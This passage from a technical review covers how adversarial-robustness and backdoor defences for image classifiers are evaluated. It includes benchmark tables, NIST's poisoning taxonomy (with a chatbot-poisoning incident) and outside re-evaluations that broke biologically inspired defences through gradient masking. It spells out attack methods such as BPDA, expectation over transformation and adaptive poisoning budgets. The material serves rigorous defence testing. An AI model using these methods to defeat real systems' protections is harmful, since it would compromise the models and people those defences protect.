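Adaptive testing became common earlier in research on evasion. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from papers that each re-examined a small group of defences, so the trend is less exact than a count of 183 papers. The additional tests were not necessarily thorough, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined.

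Backdoor researchers have been slower than evasion researchers to adopt adaptive tests, and the age of the papers does not explain the delay. Of the 183 papers, 135 date from 2023 or later, when adaptive tests were already standard in evasion research. Even if every paper that considered an adaptive attacker were among those 135, more than a fifth of the recent papers would not have considered one.

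### Fifteen defences on harder data

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues chose defences with working public code. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained three convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, and one vision transformer, a newer design. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences on clean data. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing.

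The five attacks were BadNets, which adds a small patch; Blended, which overlays a faint second image; WaNet; AdvDoor, which adds a computed noise pattern; and Narcissus, the only clean-label attack. The introduction mentions re-evaluation against adaptive attacks, but all five attacks were fixed, meaning nobody redesigned them for a particular defence.

The table gives results at a poison rate of 5%, averaged over networks and attacks. The first row, for undefended networks, is an average over all the poison rates.

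| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 71% | 74% |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
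| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

NAD and PDB gave the best combination of clean accuracy and protection on the two easier data sets. NAD retrains the suspect network to imitate a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on clean images. PDB plants a second backdoor, controlled by the defender, to override the attacker's. On MNIST, both kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and attack success between about 10% and 18%. On CIFAR-100, they still stopped most attacks but lost roughly twelve points of clean accuracy.

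Neither PDB nor NAD worked on ImageNet-1K. PDB did not finish within the ten-hour time limit. NAD left networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is what a network scores on 1,000 classes if it predicts the same class for every image. Such a network has an attack success rate of 100% if that class is the attacker's, and zero otherwise. An average of exactly 50% would therefore make sense if half the broken networks always predicted the attacker's class.

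Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where almost no attacks succeeded against it and the network lost no noticeable accuracy. But on CIFAR-100 it left the network with a clean accuracy of only 12%, so none of the defences did well on all three data sets. Of the defences in the table, Metasift is the most similar to an immune-inspired data filter, because it is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

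Metasift's success was also shown against fewer attacks than the experiments were designed to include. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor succeeded less than 0.1% of the time against undefended networks, and Narcissus less than 2%. Both also failed on undefended MNIST networks. Abad and colleagues rightly excluded these results from their comparison, but that left only attacks that used wrong labels. Narcissus failed partly because a clean-label attacker can alter only images that already belong to the target class. Each ImageNet-1K class makes up about 0.1% of the data, well below the lowest poison rate in the experiments.

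On CIFAR-100, Narcissus did work, with an average success rate of 69% on undefended networks. Metasift and a defence called AIBD stopped it only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace came closest to a usable result, with 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. It tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part.

Narcissus may also explain why two defences seemed to work better on CIFAR-100 when more of the data was poisoned. As the poison rate rose from 1% to 5%, average attack success fell from 33.2% to 20.5% against NAD and from 36.7% to 22.0% against PDB. A whole class is exactly 1% of CIFAR-100, so the experimenters could not run Narcissus at 5%, and the averages probably fell because they no longer included this difficult attack.

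A result from a single training run may also be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed steady for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

### Who chooses the defence's settings

Defences have settings, such as the threshold above which a filter discards an image. Abad and colleagues found that most designers had chosen these settings by trial and error and gave no clear method for choosing them on an unfamiliar problem.

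A designer who tunes a defence by trial and error has information that a real defender lacks. To see whether a new threshold lowers the attack success rate, the designer has to test the network on images that contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no such images, so they can measure clean accuracy on data they trust, but not attack success. If a designer adjusts the threshold until BadNets fails, the finished defence contains information about BadNets, even if its published description never mentions that attack.

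Random variation makes the problem worse. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings that are all equally good, and the attack success rate varies around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the lowest of the 20 results will be about 11% on average. The designer would report that lowest rate, but a new run with the same setting would typically give about 30%.

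Immune-inspired defences are especially exposed to this because they have so many settings. RAILS users must choose the number of neighbours, the population size, the number of generations, the mutation rate, the value of τ and the share of the population that votes. Wang and colleagues cut the population from 1,000 to 100 between their two papers. Readers judging the later results would want to know whether scores under attack guided that choice.

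A comparison can be unfair even when each score is measured correctly. If designers tune their own defence but run its rivals with default settings, the comparison favours the new defence. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defence or spending the same effort on tuning each one.

They used default settings throughout their own experiments, and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. NAD might have kept some accuracy on ImageNet-1K with other settings. Their results are a good guide to how a defence performs when someone downloads it and runs it without tuning, but not to the best it can do.

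They also propose a score for how consistent a defence is across data sets when its settings stay the same. For one experiment, such as BadNets at 5% on a particular network, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\mathrm{ASR}_i-\mu\right|$$

where D is the collection of data sets, ASR is the attack success rate on each, and μ is the average of those rates. The final score is the mean over all experiments, and lower is better. It has to be read alongside other measures, because a defence that stopped nothing could also get a perfect score of zero. I-BAU, which tries to make a network unlearn its backdoor, was among the three most consistent defences, but it left ImageNet-1K networks with almost no clean accuracy.

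It would be fairer to choose the settings using clean data and one group of attacks, fix them, and then test on attacks that were not used to choose them. An adaptive attacker should know the final settings. For any setting that is supposed to add protection, Carlini and colleagues also suggest turning it down to see whether the attack succeeds. If the attack still fails, the protection may come from something else, or the attack itself may be faulty.

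### The evasion checklist

Carlini and colleagues published their checklist in February 2019 and wrote it for evasion. They included each item because they knew of several defences whose flaws it would have revealed. Some items test the attack and can be checked from a table of results:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step.
- Allowing larger changes to the image should never make the attack less successful. With no limit at all, it should succeed every time.
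- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
- Attacks that use gradients should usually beat those that do not.

If a result violates one of these rules, the tester should suspect the attack before crediting the defence. RAILS scored slightly better under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, an oddity that calls for checking the attack. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, but RAILS was tested with only 30 steps of Square Attack.

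Other checklist items suit defences that borrow from neurons or vision. When a defence adds random noise, the tester should first fix the noise to a single draw and check that the attack succeeds, then switch the randomness back on. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks without gradients do badly against randomised models, so the failure of such an attack on a noisy vision-inspired network is weak evidence of robustness. Gradients can also be unreliable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) mentions defences that have discontinuous activation functions or rely on vanishing gradients in its discussion of why testing is difficult. Units that compete or saturate can have these properties.

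The checklist calls for a defence that rejects suspicious inputs to be reported with a curve showing how much clean data it rejects at each threshold. An immune-inspired detector needs this curve whether it screens images from a car's camera or files for a training set, because it may catch nearly all the poison and still be useless if it discards half the clean data.

The checklist also warns against testing a defence with the same attack used to train it, because the defence may have learned to resist only that attack. This warning applies to RAILS and the face-recognition immune system, which both include adversarial training.

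Carlini and colleagues also ask designers to release their code and trained models. They note in a footnote that the team re-examining a group of 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Backdoor researchers release code fairly often, for about 80% of the surveyed papers.

A tester cannot use the checklist to decide whether a defence is good enough. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all.

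### Applying the checklist to poisoned data

The basic requirements apply to poisoning with small additions, but some of the checks on attack strength do not.

| Item in the checklist | Use for poisoning |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Applies. Add the number of poisons, control over labels and access to the training process |
| Attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it | Applies, but testing each new poison may require training a network |
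| Report clean accuracy | Applies. Also run the defence on unpoisoned data |
| A larger budget never lowers attack success | Applies only if the attacker may use less than the full budget |
| An unlimited budget gives 100% success | Reasonable if the attacker sets the labels. A clean-label attacker may run out of images in the class |
| Attacks with gradients beat those without | Does not apply to simple triggers such as the BadNets patch, which need no gradients |

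The rule about budgets needs the most care. In evasion, a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one did, so a well-run attack cannot get worse as ε grows. But a poisoner who adds more images also gives the filter more to find. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it. A filter might therefore stop 1,000 poisoned images but miss 50. An attacker allowed 1,000 can still choose to add only 50, so the tester should try several amounts up to the limit and report the one that does the most damage.

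Poisoning attacks also take longer to test than evasion attacks. An evasion attacker can try a new version of an image by running it through the network once. To find out whether a new set of poisons works, a tester generally has to train a network on it, which can take many hours on ImageNet-1K. Requirements such as doubling the number of steps therefore become time-consuming, and designers may be tempted to skip them. Training results also vary from run to run, but the checklist has no item on retraining the defended network several times. Abad and colleagues include one in their own guidelines for backdoor defences, which also call for an adaptive attacker and a report of running time.

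### Stating the threat with NIST's taxonomy

The taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, helps a tester to say exactly what an attacker is trying to do. It does not prescribe experiments. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into four kinds:

| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model gets worse on everything | Spam filled with words from ordinary email, so that the filter blocks real messages |
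| Targeted | The model fails on a few chosen inputs | The fish that the network labels a dog |
| Backdoor | The model fails when a trigger is present | The stop sign with a yellow square |
| Model poisoning | The attacker alters the model itself or updates to it | A malicious device in federated learning |

A defence can pass a test on one kind of poisoning and be useless against another. Measuring accuracy will usually reveal an availability attack, because the damage is widespread, but it will not reveal the attack in the fish example, where the poison hardly changed overall accuracy. A designer who claims that an artificial immune network neutralises "poisoned data" should say which kinds and test each.

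Vassilev and colleagues also note that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If many photographs of one breed of dog happened to include a red ball, a network might learn to associate the ball with the breed, and nothing in the data would distinguish the ball from a planted trigger. An immune-inspired detector that learns what normal data look like must therefore assume something about how poison differs from clean data. Its designers should state that assumption, and an adaptive attacker should try to violate it.

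The incidents in the taxonomy suggest that real poisoners often have a chance to study their target. Attackers have poisoned a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. In all three cases, they acted after the model's release and relied on the developer to keep updating it with new data. Designers of a defence that keeps learning, such as RAILS with its memory, should expect similar attacks.

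Vassilev and colleagues say that results are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it too, and to compare defences on several measures at once. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. In the CIFAR-100 results above, NAD is clearly better than Metasift because it has higher clean accuracy and lets fewer attacks through. Neither NAD nor PDB is clearly better than the other, because PDB is slightly more accurate and NAD lets slightly fewer attacks through, so choosing between them depends on how much accuracy the extra protection is worth.

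### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences by running every defence with the same code on the same data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark for backdoors, covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using five poison rates, four networks and four data sets. It has public code and a leaderboard. Abad and colleagues criticise the 2022 version for including only twelve defences and a narrow range of threat models, but they want the field to maintain a public list of baseline results so that each new paper need not repeat months of computing. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, also runs a programme on detecting backdoors, called TrojAI, with NIST as its tester.

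The immune-inspired work on poisoning lacks known poison rates, working attacks and competing defences tested under the same conditions. A benchmark of this kind, which pairs every attack with every defence, would supply all three. But its attacks already exist when the designers of a biologically inspired defence start work. The designers can tune their settings on those attacks, and the attacks do not change in response.

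## Outside re-evaluations of defences modelled on neurons and vision

An outside team that re-evaluates a single defence, instead of running a benchmark, can read the defence's code, work out why the published attacks failed and design a new attack accordingly. Outside teams have re-tested three defences modelled on nerve cells or eye movements, all aimed at evasion, and each lost most or all of the robustness its designers had reported.

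The cause each time was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist close to the original inputs. A tester can then mistake the failure of a gradient-based attack for robustness. Mechanisms borrowed from nerve cells are prone to gradient masking because saturation, competition, spikes and random variation all make gradients harder to compute.

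### Saturated networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the way a unit adds up many inputs, which lets many tiny changes produce a large total. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, argue that real neurons avoid this. A neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which contain channels that act like switches. These switches limit the number of inputs that can add up in simple proportion to about ten to a hundred. Much of the dendritic tree is far below or far above its switching threshold, so a small change in input makes little difference there.

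Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks in a way that pushed most units to the extremes of their range. Some of the networks used sigmoid units, whose output σ(z) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the input z increases. For these, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \sigma(h_i^l)\,\big(1-\sigma(h_i^l)\big)$$

Here h is the input to unit i in layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which increases gradually during training. A unit adds most to the penalty when its output is 0.5 and almost nothing when it is close to 0 or 1.

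Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks on MNIST with FGSM, which could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy, while an ordinary one fell to zero. Saturated networks also beat networks trained on adversarial examples, although they had not trained on any themselves. Stronger attacks did no better. In one case, an iterative attack ran for 30 million steps without getting the network to classify a 3 as a 7. They attributed this to a very flat response, in which an image can change a great deal before the output changes.

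The formula for the penalty suggests another explanation. The quantity σ(1 − σ) is the derivative of the sigmoid. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative at every sigmoid unit when computing the gradient with respect to the image. The penalty therefore shrinks the gradients that the attack needs, and rounding can turn them into zeros. For an input of 20, a sigmoid's output is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed derivative is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

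Within weeks of the defence's publication, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients of the sigmoid version. More than 98% of the gradient elements were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it left those images and their classifications unchanged.

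To fix this, they reduced the gain by multiplying the input to every sigmoid by a number below one while computing the gradient. If the input of 20 becomes 10, the output is still 0.99995, but the derivative is now about 0.00005, which a computer can handle. Their own network needed a much larger reduction, to less than a thousandth of the original gain. They built adversarial examples with the repaired gradient and then tested them on the saturated network at its normal gain. They also tested networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. In those networks, the problem was in the last step, which turns scores into probabilities, so they scaled down the scores instead.

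| Network | No attack | Standard FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli, although they checked that the weights and activations had similar distributions to the published ones. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the original robustness to be more than a numerical side effect. They did not re-test the convolutional network, for which Nayebi and Ganguli had reported the highest accuracy under attack, 98.45%.

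The 30 million steps still need explaining, because Nayebi and Ganguli report that the image did change during that attack. One possible explanation is that Adam, the optimiser they used, enlarges its steps when gradients are small, so rounding errors could have moved the image without moving it in a useful direction.

### k-winners-take-all

In many models of neural circuits, each unit suppresses its neighbours, so only the most active ones stay on. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, trace the idea to work by Stephen Grossberg in 1982 and to a 1989 generalisation from one winner to k. Their own version keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero:

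$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here y is the list of a layer's outputs. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer has four units with outputs 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k is 2, so the layer passes on only the two largest, 5 and 3.01. If a tiny change in the image raises the third output to 3.02, the third unit replaces the second as a winner. The next layer applies different weights to the two units, so the network's output can jump. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer these switches are so closely spaced that almost any small change to the image causes one. Training still works because it changes the weights, and small changes to the weights rarely cause a switch.

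Xiao and colleagues said openly that they wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". Athalye and colleagues had already defeated several defences of this kind in 2018 using backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the complete network forwards, but computes the gradient with a smooth, similar function in place of any component that has no useful gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values, for example, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth substitute for k-winners-take-all, and expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer.

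Their networks did better than ordinary ones under every white-box attack they tried. The table gives the networks' lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 across those attacks, followed by the accuracy an outside team later measured.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Xiao and colleagues | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
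| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues also looked for a common symptom of gradient masking, black-box attacks that do more damage than white-box ones. They did not find it. The adversarially trained network in the last row scored 73.4% under their black-box attack and 50.7% under the white-box attacks. But they had built the black-box examples on a different network, a test that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an outside study of defences under black-box attack, describes as weak and not adaptive. Xiao and colleagues also tried a separately trained copy of the same network, but two networks that start training from different random weights can end up with very different internal representations.

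The re-test was part of a study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, all from leading AI conferences. They chose the defences for variety rather than at random, keeping only one when several relied on the same idea, and they reported results for every defence they chose. For each, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the original tests might have gone wrong, and started with the simplest attack that could check the guess. None of the attacks needed a new technique. They sent their results to the designers, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate such attacks, though others have since tried.

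They quote the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network as 50.0%, slightly below the figure in the table. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, whereas Xiao and colleagues had used 20 to 40. The loss jumped up and down instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a line from a test image. The plot showed plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though the largest change it covered was only 0.1% of the input. The gradient at any point is correct for that point's plateau but gives no information about the jumps, and an attacker has to cross many of them to move further.

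The solution was to ignore the fine detail and look for the overall slope. An attacker can replace the loss L at an image x with its average over a cloud of nearby images:

$$\bar{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

The noise δ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which Tramèr and colleagues set to 8/255, the same as the limit on the attack. Averaging cancels out individual jumps in the loss and leaves any general upward trend. The researchers estimated the slope from 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or two million copies per image, far more than the original tests used.

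Their paper is not entirely clear about how they estimated the slope. The text describes a black-box attack that compares the loss at different points, while the printed formula averages the gradients there. The two methods give different results on a surface with jumps, because averaging the gradients on plateaus misses the jumps. But the attack produced adversarial examples, so the defence failed whichever method they used.

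The last row of the table matters most for anyone adding a biological mechanism to an existing defence. Adversarial training alone gives substantial robustness, but adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of it. During adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the network and trains it on the resulting images. If gradient masking makes those attacks fail, the network trains on images that are barely adversarial and does not learn to resist a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other combined defences.

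### Ensemble everything everywhere

Even when a person stares at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that even the smallest of these moves the image by more than the finest detail the eye can resolve. The larger jumps between points of gaze also change how sharp and colourful an object appears. Microsaccades are usually thought to stop the image from fading, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust.

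The defence gives the classifier several versions of each picture at once. For the CIFAR photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, it makes copies that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the small copies and stacks all four into a single input.

The defence also uses predictions from many layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car usually leaves dog-like activations in the intermediate layers. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer they used and combined the results with a voting rule called CrossMax. With a plain average, an attacker could win by pushing one layer to an extreme score. The idea for CrossMax came from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest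 bid, so a single extreme bid does not set the price.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so the layer's top-scoring class gets zero. For each class, it then subtracts the highest of the resulting scores across layers from that class's score in every layer. Finally, it ranks each class's scores across layers and takes the one at a fixed position, the third highest in the published code. The invented example below has three layers and takes the middle score.

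| Layer | Dog, original score | Car, original score | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Final, under attack | 1 | 20 | −19 | 0 |
| Combined | 4.0 (average) | 8.3 (average) | 0 (middle score) | −2 (middle score) |

The average makes the picture a car because of one extreme score, while CrossMax makes it a dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They used no adversarial training, yet the CIFAR-100 figure was five points above the best existing defence. As further evidence of robustness, they reported that when they optimised an image so that their model would assign it to a given class, the changes resembled that class to a person, too. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something like noise.

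Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public, and the versions the team could train scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A plot of the loss around an image showed tall spikes in every direction. Most of the spikes disappeared when the team held the random noise and shifts constant, so randomness caused much of the gradient masking.

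The standard answer to randomness is to average the gradient over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Here f is the classifier's output and r is one random draw of everything that varies. Zhang and colleagues found that the result improved with more draws per step, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

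CrossMax was a separate obstacle. When the team replaced it with a plain average, attacks on the altered model succeeded much more often, either because CrossMax had made the model robust or because it had masked the gradient. To find out which, they built adversarial examples on the altered model and ran them on the real one. They worked there too, so CrossMax had largely been masking the gradient. A transfer attack of this kind can be strong because the two models share all their weights, whereas the networks in the k-winners-take-all tests were trained separately.

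| Attack (each PGD row adds to the one above) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

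Plain PGD with many steps was already a stronger attack than AutoAttack. The figures come from 100 test images, so the last row has a sampling error of roughly three points. The defence may retain a little robustness, since ordinary networks usually keep almost none at this limit.

The human-looking perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, because models that are not robust can also produce them, even though robust models often do. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same in ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences they evaluated.

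An attack that averages over a defence's randomness can still fail if it optimises for the wrong goal. Another of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers tested it with PGD and EOT, and reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples in one setting. But PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector could spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images to make their scores, averaged over the noise, match those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them. The same approach would be natural to try against an immune-inspired detector that flags whatever looks abnormal.

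### Testing the attack first

Zhang and colleagues had another reason to distrust the original test of the defence. Before building their own attack, they ran the designers' attack on a version of the model that they had deliberately made vulnerable. The designers' attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time, although one always existed.

Programmers call a small check of a single component a unit test. Roland Zimmermann and three colleagues designed this one and describe it in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test image, the tester does the following:

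1. Draw random variations of the image, some well inside the limit ε and some exactly on it.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Each variation on the limit is now an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted distance and the model puts it in a different class from the original.
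4. Run the attack. If it finds no adversarial example, it is too weak.

The tester also tries random guessing with a similar number of attempts. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The tester can adjust the difficulty, mainly by changing the number of variations and where the boundary between the groups lies.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% and applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences, a set that partly overlaps with Tramèr's. Eleven of the attacks failed the test. One of them found only 4% of the planted examples, which the team traced to a part of the network that kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

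The test can also miss errors. One of the two attacks that passed had a sound algorithm, but its users had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error. The unit test could not reveal this mistake because its vulnerable model classifies every original image correctly.

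A defence that rejects suspicious inputs needs two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version, and one that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both. Designers of immune-inspired detectors could use both versions to test evasion attacks. RAILS would need a modified version because it classifies inputs by a vote among neighbours instead of a final layer.

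### A bug in the attack

The first re-evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, from November 2024, reported that the defence's robust accuracy was close to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes implementation errors in the attack behind that result. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of every change, got different results and then examined the attackers' code.

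The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The changes therefore accumulated to about 16/255 after the second round and 24/255 after the third, and could reach 160/255 after 20. No classifier could have passed this test, because changes of more than half the brightness range are enough to erase any image.

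Jie Zhang, the first author of the re-evaluation, confirmed the error in an email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The team corrected the attack and combined its results with those of a second group that had been testing the defence independently. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version, where the researchers thank Fort for finding the bug.

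The team also changed its procedure so that one script runs the attack and saves the altered images to disk, and a second script tests them against the original defence and the original photographs. An error in the attack's own record of its changes can no longer affect the final score, and anyone can look at the saved images. A unit test with planted examples would not have been an adequate safeguard unless the tester measured the distance separately, because an attack that exceeds the limit finds those examples more easily.

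Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. Fort tested a stronger model, which combines all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. The corrected 14% comes from a smaller published model and a different attack, so the two results are compatible. Running the corrected attack on the stronger model would settle the dispute, but nobody has reported doing so.

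Fort's other objection is that it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error when the alteration also changes what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two altered images that had misled the model, a house that it took for a road and a sea that it took for a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong answers as the model. However, two selected images cannot show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial examples had changes that a person could interpret. Researchers could run a larger experiment in which people label a random sample of the successful attacks.

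### Spiking networks

The newest work of this kind covers spiking neural networks, which imitate neurons more closely. A spiking unit adds incoming signals to a running total, its membrane potential, which leaks away over time. When the potential passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets. The unit's output at any moment is either 0 or 1, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

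Researchers can still train these networks because they replace the true slope with a surrogate gradient, a smooth bump centred on the threshold. This is the same trick as BPDA. A common choice is

$$g(x)=\frac{\alpha}{2\big[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x)^2\big]}$$

where x is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α sets how sharp the bump is. A sharp bump is closer to the unit's real behaviour but almost zero for any unit that is not near its threshold. A wide bump gives every unit a usable slope, though a less accurate one.

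Testers have commonly attacked a spiking network with the same surrogate gradient used to train it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and instead tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. Some networks that learn by more brain-like local rules send error signals backwards through random connections. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) reports that gradients computed through those connections can be ineffective for an attack, so it computes the gradients on a substitute model used only for testing.

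Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, went further and adjusted the bump separately for every unit, time step and image. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who built RAILS.) They measure how far a gradient has vanished by the share of the bump's area that lies closer to the threshold than the unit's potential does:

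$$G(x)=\int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt$$

If G is close to 1, the bump has fallen almost to zero at that distance, so the unit contributes almost nothing to the gradient. To keep the average of G below a chosen level, the attack sets α to a constant divided by the unit's average distance from the threshold, which is updated as the attack proceeds. Units farther from their thresholds therefore get wider bumps. The constant comes from a search for the value that makes the attack strongest.

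Even with better gradients, PGD had not converged after hundreds of steps, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues also designed a version that adapts its step size to each pixel. They tested the combination at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a moving-image version of CIFAR-10. They attacked spiking networks hardened with four kinds of adversarial training, two of them designed for such networks. The new attack succeeded substantially more often than earlier ones across training methods, network designs and types of neuron. In the paper, presented at CVPR 2026, a large computer-vision conference, they conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. The work comes from a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so this is criticism from within the field.

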